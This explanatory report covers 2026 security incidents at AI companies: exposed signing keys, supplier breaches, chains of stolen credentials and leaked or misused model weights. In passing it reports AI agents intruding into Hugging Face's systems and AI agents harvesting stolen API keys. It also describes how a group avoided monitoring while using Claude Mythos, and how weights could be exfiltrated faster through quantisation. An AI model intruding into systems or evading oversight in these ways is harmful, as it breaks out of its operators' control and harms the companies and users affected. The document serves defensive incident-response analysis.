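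In August, criminals set up fake Codex download pages with instructions for visitors to paste commands into their Macs, according to TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex*. The commands installed password-stealing malware. Nothing connects this scheme with OpenAI's exposed keys, and the criminals did not need a signature from OpenAI to carry it out.

Some companies allow only apps on an approved list to run on their computers, and some of those lists identify each app by a number calculated from its certificate. OpenAI told companies with such lists to update them. Companies that identified its apps by the developer number Apple had assigned to OpenAI might not have to change anything, because that number stayed the same.

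### The TanStack attack

On 11 May, three days after OpenAI revoked the old certificate, attackers published malicious versions of another set of popular libraries, called TanStack. Sharma reports 84 malicious versions across 42 packages in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), TanStack said the attackers had tampered with a store of reusable files that its automated release system trusted. This let them obtain the token the system used to publish new versions, without stealing anyone's password.

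On 13 May, OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had infected two employees' devices. It searched the code repositories they could open for credentials and copied some. The repositories also contained OpenAI's signing certificates. OpenAI said the attack had "impacted" its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, but it didn't say whether the attackers took those keys. It described replacing them as a precaution.

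OpenAI isolated the infected devices and accounts, logged users out and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code. For its Mac apps, it first blocked new notarizations and scheduled revocation for later, as it had in April.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 31 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Where the malware ran | The process that signs Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
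| Did the attackers take credentials? | Probably not, according to OpenAI | Yes, though perhaps not signing keys |
| Signing keys exposed | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| Public notice | 10 April | 13 May |
| Revocation of the Mac certificate | 8 May | 12 June (planned) |
| Exposure window | 38 days | 32 days |

OpenAI may not have kept to its revocation date of 12 June. Its notice still gave that date on 10 June, but Sharma, writing in August, gives the deadline as 26 June. If OpenAI postponed the revocation until then, the exposure window was 46 days.

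OpenAI gave users 30 days to update, about the same as the 28 it gave in April, even though this time the attackers had definitely taken something and seemed likely to use it. The group behind the campaign, TeamPCP, threatened to leak source code from the AI company Mistral and asked for $25,000, according to The Hacker News. Stolen keys might therefore have reached buyers who intended to use them. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI urges macOS users to update after TanStack supply chain attack* (2026) advised people to install the new versions at once, because the compromised certificates would stay in use until they did.

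Under the invented figures above, a 50 per cent chance of theft would have justified immediate revocation, because waiting would cost $2.5 million on average and save only $800,000. This result holds if blocking notarization prevents 90 per cent of the loss, as assumed above. If it prevents 99 per cent, a thief could do at most $500,000 of damage, and waiting would be cheaper even if theft were certain. So the case for waiting in May depended much more on how well the block worked than it had in April.

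That block protected only Macs. Windows doesn't require notarization, so a thief with the Windows key could have signed a program that Windows would identify as OpenAI's. OpenAI said it had found no malware signed with any of its certificates and that Windows users didn't need to do anything. Its notice gave a revocation date only for the Mac certificate.

### Protections that hadn't reached every device

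After the Axios attack, OpenAI sped up work on several protections. It began setting a minimum age for new packages on its computers and installing software to check where packages came from. It was introducing these in stages when the TanStack attack happened, and the two infected devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

The minimum age requirement would probably have blocked the malicious packages. A check on their origin might well have passed them, because they came from TanStack's real release system.

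Companies have good reason to introduce a new setting gradually, since a mistake in it could stop everyone's work at once. But a nearly finished rollout can offer much less protection than it seems. If a company has protected 90 per cent of its devices and a malicious package reaches 20 of the company's devices at random, the chance that all 20 are protected is only about 12 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so the malware will probably infect at least one.

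Devices that can reach signing keys should therefore come first in the rollout. OpenAI didn't say how it chose the order, or why two employees' devices could still reach the keys for four platforms six weeks after the Axios attack. It said it had been strengthening the protection of credentials in its automated systems. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module, as DigiNotar did, would have stopped the malware from copying them, but an intruder might still have used them to sign things, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

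## What happens when a first response misses some of the stolen credentials?

After the TanStack attack, OpenAI replaced every credential in the code repositories that the infected devices could open. An owner who doesn't know everything an intruder could reach may replace most of the stolen credentials but miss one that still works. Something like this seems to have happened in October 2026 to Cursor, a SpaceX company that makes a code editor with built-in AI assistants. The incident began at one of Cursor's suppliers, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers.

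### From Fireworks to Cursor's marketplace

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The intruder had read environment variables, settings that a program loads when it starts and that often include passwords and API keys. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or customers' queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

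A second breach followed on 23 October, when attackers got into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day someone used that access to reach the machines and more customer data. Fireworks said it noticed this the same day.

Cursor had given Fireworks an access key so that the two companies could share data. In *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, Rojas (2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that an attacker obtained this key. The key gave read-only access to a single storage area, so Cursor had limited it fairly well, but the company had been less careful about what it stored there.

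The storage contained records of sessions with Cursor's AI coding agents, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. The records could include anything a user typed or the agent read in a file, and some contained unredacted API credentials. Cursor said this affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of its customers. But the attacker used some of the credentials to get into online tools that Cursor itself used, and found archived code, support data and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

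Cursor's monitoring systems detected the activity. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the company then revoked the key it had given Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services as a precaution. But by then the attacker had another credential, which they could use to publish to the marketplace where Cursor's users get extensions (add-ons for the editor). Cursor said this credential was in the data stolen from its internal systems. So a search of the shared storage alone might have missed it.

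On 29 October the attacker used this credential to put altered copies of Claude Code, an extension made by the AI company Anthropic, on Cursor's marketplace. They were available for about 11 hours, and Cursor said at most 5,000 users received one. The altered extension tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's computer. Cursor said this would have failed on most Windows and Mac computers, because it required administrator rights that the extension normally lacked.

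Cursor removed the copies, shut down the marketplace and rebuilt it. It also stopped running models through Fireworks, replaced exposed credentials and redeployed its production systems. Uninstalling the altered extension did not remove the attacker's access, so users who had installed it had to remove that access separately and replace any credentials the attacker could have reached from their computers.

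| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which credentials worked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach | Fireworks is still revoking stolen credentials on 9 November |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks's development machines | Any customer keys stored there work until somebody revokes them |
| By 29 October | An attacker copies Cursor's shared storage and enters its internal tools | The Fireworks key and some credentials in the storage work |
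| Apparently before 29 October | Cursor notices and begins revoking | The Fireworks key stops working, but the marketplace credential still works |
| 29 October | The attacker publishes the altered extension | The marketplace credential works |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last malicious activity it detected | Cursor has reported no later misuse |
| 3 November | Notion, another Fireworks customer, disconnects and deletes its data there | Any valid keys in the stolen Notion chats still work |
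| 11 November | Notion revokes its own keys that it found in those chats | Other companies' keys work until their owners replace them |

Only TecnoAndroid puts Cursor's first revocations before 29 October. Rojas and Network Security Magazine list them among Cursor's other measures without a date. If Cursor revoked nothing until after the attack on its marketplace, its mistake was noticing the intruder too late, and there was no incomplete first response. Either way, the attacker had a working marketplace credential on 29 October.

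It is also unclear which Fireworks breach exposed Cursor's key. If it was the first and Fireworks warned Cursor promptly, Cursor might have had more than three weeks to revoke the key and search the storage, compared with five days if it was the second. Inc. Russia attributes the losses of Cursor, Notion and Uber to the second breach, but that can't be right for Uber, which heard about its loss two weeks earlier.

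On 30 October Cursor told users that they faced no ongoing risk from the incident, according to Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected*. That may have been true of the extension, which Cursor had removed, but two days later the company was still blocking malicious activity from the attacker.

### Why one stolen credential leads to others

Programs have to store the credentials they use to access other programs, and people paste credentials into messages, support requests and AI chats. An intruder who gets into one system is therefore likely to find credentials for others.

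Suppose an intruder steals key A, which opens a folder containing keys B and C. Key B opens a support system, where an old message from an employee contains key D. The owner revokes A, searches the folder and revokes B and C. But the intruder has already copied D and can still use it. To find D, the owner has to check what B could open, then do the same for D and any further keys until the search turns up no new ones.

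An intruder can go through these steps quickly. The security company Sysdig studied an attack on an Amazon cloud account that began with keys left in public storage. The attacker gained full administrator rights in less than ten minutes and then used 19 separate identities in the account, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. The attacker also created new keys. A list of secrets made before the attack would not include these keys, so responders have to look for new credentials as well as stolen ones.

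Customers of Qubole, a company that processes large amounts of data, had a similar problem in October. Dozens of them had once given Qubole's cloud account access to their own. Some no longer used this connection but had never removed it, and an intruder who took over two Qubole identities could still get in. In one case the intruder collected 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*. A company that checked only its current suppliers would have missed the unused connection.

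Attackers can also use stolen AI keys to fund the search for more keys. Amazon found that attackers had spent about a month using AI agents to collect keys from exposed AI applications, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool. The attackers used keys from this pool to run the agents' AI models at the key owners' expense.

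### Finding all of them

Responders can start from the inventory of keys that NIST recommends, if it also records what each key opens. Cursor's case shows that such an inventory is hard to keep complete. A company can list the keys it issues, but it may not know about a key in an old agent session or an email to customer support. Responders therefore also have to search everything the intruder could read, using software that recognises credentials by their format.

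Access logs record what the intruder opened and which credentials they used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used such a log in July, after an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models. The intruding AI agents had taken cloud credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the order of events from a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and work out which credentials they had touched. It said this took hours instead of the usual days.

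The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

Logs may not record every file an intruder reads, and a company's own logs don't show somebody using its stolen key on a supplier's system. If an intruder reads 30 files that each contain a different credential, and the logs record 90% of what was read, an owner who replaces only the credentials in the logged files will miss three on average.

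Responders therefore do better to assume that the intruder read everything within reach, unless they have strong evidence otherwise. DigiNotar eventually took a similar approach to its forged certificates. The company will have the extra work of replacing many secrets that nobody stole, but replacing a credential usually takes little effort, and one overlooked credential was enough to compromise Cursor's marketplace.

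Replacing a credential may not be enough if the intruder has already used it to log in. Cloud services often give a program temporary access after checking its key, and that access can continue after the owner revokes the key. Qubole's customers were therefore advised to end active sessions as well as replace exposed credentials. They were also advised to check their logs from 1 October, about two weeks before the known attack began, and to remove connections they no longer used.

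Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew they had touched. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. This order makes sense because the known stolen credentials are the most urgent and a company can't replace everything at once. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review their recent account activity while it was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer data.

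A thorough search can take months. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, suffered a breach in April (Vercel, 2026). A later, wider review found a small number of compromised accounts that the company's first response had missed. It also found other accounts that showed signs of compromise but were apparently unrelated to the April breach. Vercel didn't declare its remedial work complete until 16 October, about six months after the breach.

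### How Fireworks's account grew

A customer that relies on a supplier's first report may stop looking for stolen credentials too early. Fireworks initially described its first breach as unauthorised access to a limited number of accounts and said it had found no evidence of access to models or training data. On 9 November it reported that the breach had also exposed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

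Fireworks may have been honest both times, since investigators learn more as they go through the records. But the first statement reflected only a few days of investigation, and customers couldn't tell how likely that investigation was to find everything. The same article cites an unnamed source who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks has not published its own figure.

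Notion's experience was similar but faster. Notion makes software for shared notes and documents and used Fireworks for some of its AI features. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) summarises the timeline Notion published. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which at first seemed to be artificial test data. On 6 November, Fireworks said they might have accessed customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed that they had taken transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant.

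### How three customers responded

Before this confirmation, on the morning of 3 November, when Notion still appeared to have lost only test data, it cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there. It therefore stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks. It also switched off Insights, the feature that showed customers how their staff used its assistant. These were modest sacrifices, and the decision protected Notion against anything else that might go wrong at Fireworks.

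The deletion couldn't protect data that the attackers already had. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* points out that users had typed passwords and API keys into some of the chats, and that these credentials still worked. On 11 November Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it found in affected messages, eight days after deleting the data and three days after Fireworks confirmed the theft. If the attackers took the transcripts in the second breach, on 24 October, they could have used those keys for up to 18 days.

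Notion couldn't revoke keys that belonged to other services. It advised affected customers to treat anything sensitive in their chats as exposed and to replace any credentials they had typed in. Most of the stolen transcripts didn't identify the writer or their workspace, which protected people's privacy but may have made it harder to warn the right person. Notion said the breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces.

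Deleting the data quickly also carried a risk, because a company that destroys its only copy can no longer search it for credentials. Notion examined affected messages on 11 November, so a usable copy must have survived somewhere. Notion also said Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep its data, but its notice doesn't explain why Fireworks had the transcripts.

Uber had acted earlier, cutting its data connections with the supplier after Fireworks alerted it on 9 October. According to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor*, Uber determined four days later that the intruder had accessed personal information, including drivers' names, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber can't issue new driving licences, so it offered the affected drivers credit monitoring.

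Notion reacted within a day of its own warning, but it was still connected to Fireworks almost four weeks after Uber had been warned. If a customer had left after the first breach and deleted its data, the second intruder would have found nothing of that customer's to take at Fireworks. That is easier to see in hindsight. Fireworks had disclosed the first breach publicly but had also said there was no sign of access to training data or queries, and customers can't leave a supplier every time it reports an incident. They could at least have replaced the keys they had given Fireworks and checked what those keys gave access to.

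Cursor needed to do more than either of them because the attacker had moved from Fireworks's systems into Cursor's. Disconnecting from Fireworks would not have cancelled the marketplace credential.

### Asking every customer to replace their keys

A supplier that can't tell whose keys an intruder took can ask all its customers to replace theirs. Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI models, did this in May 2026. Customers store their API keys with Braintrust so it can send requests to AI models for them. On 4 May, after a report of suspicious behaviour, the company found that someone had accessed one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It locked the account, replaced its internal secrets and emailed customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

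Braintrust had confirmed only one affected customer, while three others had reported suspicious increases in their use of AI services. It still recommended in an email that every customer replace the keys stored with it, and told them to check the timestamps to make sure the keys had changed. Customers who followed this advice didn't need to know how many others the intruder had affected. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that a spokesperson called the email a precaution and said there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", which is odd given that Braintrust had confirmed an affected customer.

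The hosting company Northflank went further on 30 October, after a warning from Wiz. It told customers to assume the intruder had obtained all their environment variables, and to revoke and replace the credentials in them. Some customers later reported that someone had used their AI keys without permission.

Wiz investigated two cases in which a company's keys were stolen from one of the affected platforms. In both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes, but heavy use began only later. This suggests that such a warning can give customers some time to respond.

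| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| First test of the stolen key | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seven days later |
| Requests | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Share that succeeded | About 90% | More than half |

Wiz estimated that the two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Replacing the keys within three days would have avoided nearly all of that cost. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and an attacker who wants data instead of free computing may not wait. Even a one-day delay can be expensive. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen stolen access to AI models cost a company more than $100,000 in a single day.

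### "Black October"

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building or running AI applications, including Fireworks and Northflank, that reported security incidents in October and early November. Wiz called the series "Black October", according to TecnoAndroid. In several cases the intruders were looking for keys to AI models, which they could use at the owner's expense or resell.

The name suggests more coordination than Wiz could show. Infobae reports that Wiz found neither a common flaw nor enough evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group. Fireworks blamed its first breach on a criminal group seeking to sell access to AI models, but several other cases were still under investigation. A shared market for stolen keys could explain the similarities, since it gives unconnected criminals the same reason to attack the same kind of company. If so, stopping one group would not make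 the other platforms safe. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its breach.

Others in the security industry use "Black October" more broadly, for that month's series of major breaches, which they attribute to AI tools. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that requests for Wiz to investigate suspected breaches tripled. On 29 October, the day the altered extension appeared on Cursor's marketplace, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Companies that planned to wait for outside investigators before deciding which credentials to replace might not have been able to hire any.

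## What can a developer do once a model is out of its hands?

Cursor and Notion could cancel a stolen key once they found it. But according to Inc. Russia, the data that attackers took from Fireworks also included model weights. Nobody can cancel those, so whoever has a copy can run the model for as long as they keep the file.

A developer has much more control when strangers get into a model that still runs on servers where it can cut off their access. In April 2026, strangers got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) described Mythos as "leaked", as journalists had described Meta's LLaMA in 2023. But Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights, while Anthropic, as far as anyone has reported, lost control only of who could use Mythos.

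### Why nobody can revoke a copy

Revocation makes other computers refuse a stolen password or signature. It doesn't work on stolen weights, because the thief can load them onto a suitable computer and run the model without contacting its developer. The developer could build a licence check into the software that runs the model, but the thief can use other software.

Encrypting a model's weights helps if a thief gets the file without the key. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer may be able to copy them in decrypted form.

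The developer's best chance is to interrupt the copying, because a file that fills terabytes takes a while to move. A developer can lengthen the delay by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
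| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

An incomplete copy is of little use, because every answer passes through all the model's layers. But a thief can first shrink the file by rounding its numbers, which is called quantisation. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the times in the table to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. The delay helps only if somebody is watching. RAND notes that most people and programs that use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

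### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. No central server held the file, so Meta could not stop the downloads by shutting one down. Within another week or so, a programmer published software that could run the smaller models on a laptop.

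Meta told The Verge that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It sent GitHub a takedown notice over a tool that helped people download the weights. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release. The next month Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use.

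The leak alone doesn't explain this change, since Meta had published other models before and had commercial reasons to publish this one. But the new policy made the leak nearly irrelevant, because few people would look for a pirated copy of an older model when they could legally download a better one. A developer that considers its model dangerous can't solve the problem this way.

A model from the French company Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". People who tried it noticed that it performed much like Mistral's unpublished models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described the model as old and said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Mistral didn't demand its removal, but Mensch commented on the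 Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving credit.

Mistral hardly changed its release policy. It already published some models and sold access to others. In February it offered its new flagship, Mistral Large, only to paying customers, and in April it published the weights of another model, Mixtral 8x22B.

RAND cites the Meta and Mistral leaks as one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Neither seems to have involved a break-in. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, any of whom could pass them on.

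### Tracing a leaked copy

Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked, but a developer can mark weights by making tiny changes that don't affect the model's answers. Suppose it picks 20 places in the file and slightly raises or lowers the number in each. That allows about a million patterns (2²⁰), so every customer can get a different one. If a copy turns up online, the developer can compare it with the original to find the pattern and identify which customer received that copy.

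Quantisation, which rounds the model's weights, might reverse some of these marks, so the developer can repeat each mark in 25 places and go by the majority. If rounding reverses one in five of the repeats at random, the chance of misreading any of the 20 marks is under 1 per cent. Someone who knows about the watermark can do more damage than rounding does, by retraining the model or by comparing two customers' copies to see where they differ.

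The watermark shows whose copy leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it, because an intruder could have taken the file from an innocent customer. It also doesn't stop people from using the copy. It mainly helps the developer identify which customer to cut off before sending out the next model.

### The Claude Code leak and the limits of takedown notices

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Companies usually compress such code before they release it, which makes it hard to read. This release also included a source map, a file that programmers use to turn the compressed code back into the original, so anyone who downloaded the update could recover about half a million lines. The leak didn't include the weights of the Claude models or, according to Anthropic, any customer data or credentials.

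People quickly copied the code to GitHub, and Anthropic asked GitHub to take the copies down. GitHub removed about 8,100 repositories, many of which contained only code that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Anthropic said it hadn't meant to affect those and withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 copies of it. By then programmers were rewriting the tool in other languages, and a copyright notice may not apply to a rewritten version.

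Takedown notices can still help by keeping a stolen file off the big websites, where most casual users would look for it, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy. Model weights pose a further difficulty because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers that a computer produced in training.

Anthropic described the Claude Code leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". There is a good case for calling it a packaging error, since nobody broke in and Anthropic had no intruder to remove or stolen password to replace. Anthropic is also right that it wasn't a security breach, if "breach" means a break-in.

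But a secret is just as exposed when its owner publishes it as when somebody steals it. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes exploiting misconfigured systems, because attackers look for such mistakes. Less than a week earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed Anthropic's drafts about Mythos, and the company blamed that on human error too. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer, and its source code shows how it decides which commands need permission. An attacker who can read those rules can look for gaps in them. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a well-designed tool should be safe even when attackers can read its code, but Anthropic would have to check that Claude Code is.

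Anthropic's description therefore gets the cause right but makes the result sound less serious than it was. The company said it was taking steps to prevent another such release. It could do little else, because it could not make the code secret again.

### Planning for a model that someone else has

RAND's report on preventing theft describes planning for the harm after a theft as important but out of scope. What a thief can do with the weights determines some of what such a plan would need.

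The developer first has to close the route the thief used, or it may lose the next model in the same way. It should also assume that the thief can study the stolen model in private. Finding a way around a hosted model's safeguards takes thousands of odd requests, which the developer can see and block. The thief can try those requests on the stolen copy instead, and then send the hosted version only the ones that worked. The developer therefore has reason to change the filters on the version it still runs.

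The developer has tested what the model can do, so it is well placed to warn the people whom a thief might attack. If the model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can fix the flaws that it would find. Mozilla used Claude Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. If criminals then stole Mythos, they couldn't use those flaws against anyone who had updated Firefox. This works best when software makers get access to the model before the theft, because afterwards the thief may exploit a flaw before they fix it.

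A stolen model that can help people make weapons is harder to plan for, because no software update protects the victims.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A rival company or government that has the weights may learn those techniques, so a developer that had expected a two-year lead would have to plan on a shorter one.

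### The messages stolen from OpenAI

A rival can also steal those techniques without taking any weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public didn't learn of the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

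Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider know-how harder to protect than model weights, because weights fill terabytes while a person can pick up a good idea in conversation. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired a year's improvements could do the same work with about a third of the computing power. The hacker presumably got much less than that, since many of the improvements came from published research and a forum would contain only part of the rest. Even so, a company can't recall or watermark the ideas it loses.

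OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security and didn't inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

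OpenAI's decision not to tell the public is fairly easy to defend, because customers had no stolen passwords to replace and an announcement might have encouraged other hackers. The decision not to tell the police is harder to defend, because it relied on OpenAI's own judgment of who the hacker was. The FBI could have checked that judgment against information that a company doesn't have. Even if OpenAI was right that the hacker was a private individual, that person could have sold the stolen information to a government.

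Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent members of the board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to keep foreign governments, particularly China's, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason, and that what the company called a leak was a harmless planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. It also disputed his account of its security, including this incident, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

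Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may have been talking about different events. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had first shown the memo to colleagues and sent it to board members after "a major security incident" a few weeks later. If OpenAI is right that it had reported the forum theft to the board before he arrived, the incident he described must have happened later. Neither has published enough to settle this, or to show who was right about OpenAI's security at the time.

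In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US government, gained access to internal Anthropic data while testing the company's defences under a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Cathedral's staff tried for several days without success. Its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

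Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of this before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. It also informed federal officials. It had less choice than OpenAI about going public, because Cathedral had written a report and the Washington Post had seen a draft. Anthropic accused Cathedral of hiding the full extent of its actions. If that is right, Anthropic had to work out for itself what Cathedral had read, even though Cathedral had reported the intrusion.

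### Strangers using Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies and non-profit organisations. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of other people had been using it since its release earlier that month and still had access.

The group that got into Mythos did so with the help of two earlier security failures. TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, had tampered with an open-source tool called LiteLLM. Another group, Lapsus$, used this to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, and steal its data. The stolen data showed how Anthropic named its models' online addresses, which helped the first group guess the address of Mythos. One of that group's members worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had a login for some of Anthropic's services, and that login evidently also worked for Mythos.

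The safer approach is to check, for each request, whether the account has permission to use the requested model. Replacing the address with one that was harder to guess would have been a poor fix, because many people see an address and many programs log it. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the system should be safe even if everyone knows the address.

Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided asking Mythos about cybersecurity and gave it simple jobs, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A monitor for dangerous requests would have missed this, but comparing every account using Mythos with the list of approved customers might have caught the group on the first day.

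Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its suppliers. The wording suggests that it may have learned of the problem from the journalists, although it didn't say so. A spokesperson later said that the incident had not affected Anthropic's own systems or spread beyond the supplier's, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. That is reassuring about the model's weights but less so about who could use Mythos, since the group had been using it without getting into Anthropic's systems.

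Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its inquiry, so it is unclear when the group lost access, what else it asked the model to do, and whether it also reached other unreleased models, as Tom's Hardware says it may have. If it did, blocking only Mythos's address would have left the others accessible.

Anthropic was mostly responsible for checking who could log in and what each login could open, though the contractor's login was certainly the way in. Anthropic had set those permissions, and it had told the public that the model was too dangerous for general release. The Next Web divides the blame more evenly, arguing that the supplier's security failed as much as Anthropic's control of its model did.

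Anthropic could end the unauthorised use by cancelling the login, which Meta could never do with LLaMA, but it could not take back the answers the group had already received. This hardly matters for a few websites, but it would matter if the group had asked for a list of flaws in a bank's software, or had collected enough answers to train another model to imitate Mythos. RAND counts such imitation, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model. Distillation requires a great many answers, so a developer that cuts off access early prevents most of it.

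### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The LLaMA and Miqu leaks came from people who had been given copies, or from someone close to them. Fireworks has confirmed that attackers took its customers' weights, but nobody has said that any were from a frontier model.

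How much we can infer from this silence depends on what the thief wanted. A thief who publishes the model makes the theft obvious. Users identified Miqu within days from its writing style, and they would probably recognise a leading company's model just as fast, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has leaked a current frontier model onto the open internet.

A government that wanted a model for its own use would keep the theft secret, as the British kept secret that they had broken Enigma. The public would hear of it only if the developer noticed the theft and disclosed it. If developers noticed half of such thefts and disclosed one in five of those, only one theft in ten would become public. Someone who had put the chance of a secret theft at 10 per cent should therefore lower it only to about 9 per cent after hearing of none.

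These figures are invented, but there is some evidence that the real ones are low. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials who specialise in information security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-funded government attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Outsiders can't check what the officials said, and attacks in general may be a poor guide to attacks on AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND report's lead author discusses why current best practice may not keep such attackers out.

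Even a theft that someone has noticed can stay private for a long time. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022. The public learned of it in March 2024, when US prosecutors announced charges against him. The theft of messages from OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, although the whole staff had heard about it at a meeting.

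Laws that require developers to report such incidents could make a lack of reports better evidence that none occurred. But developers can't report a theft they never notice, and a thief who has copied the weights has no need to return and risk detection.

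## What do developers do when their safety measures fail?

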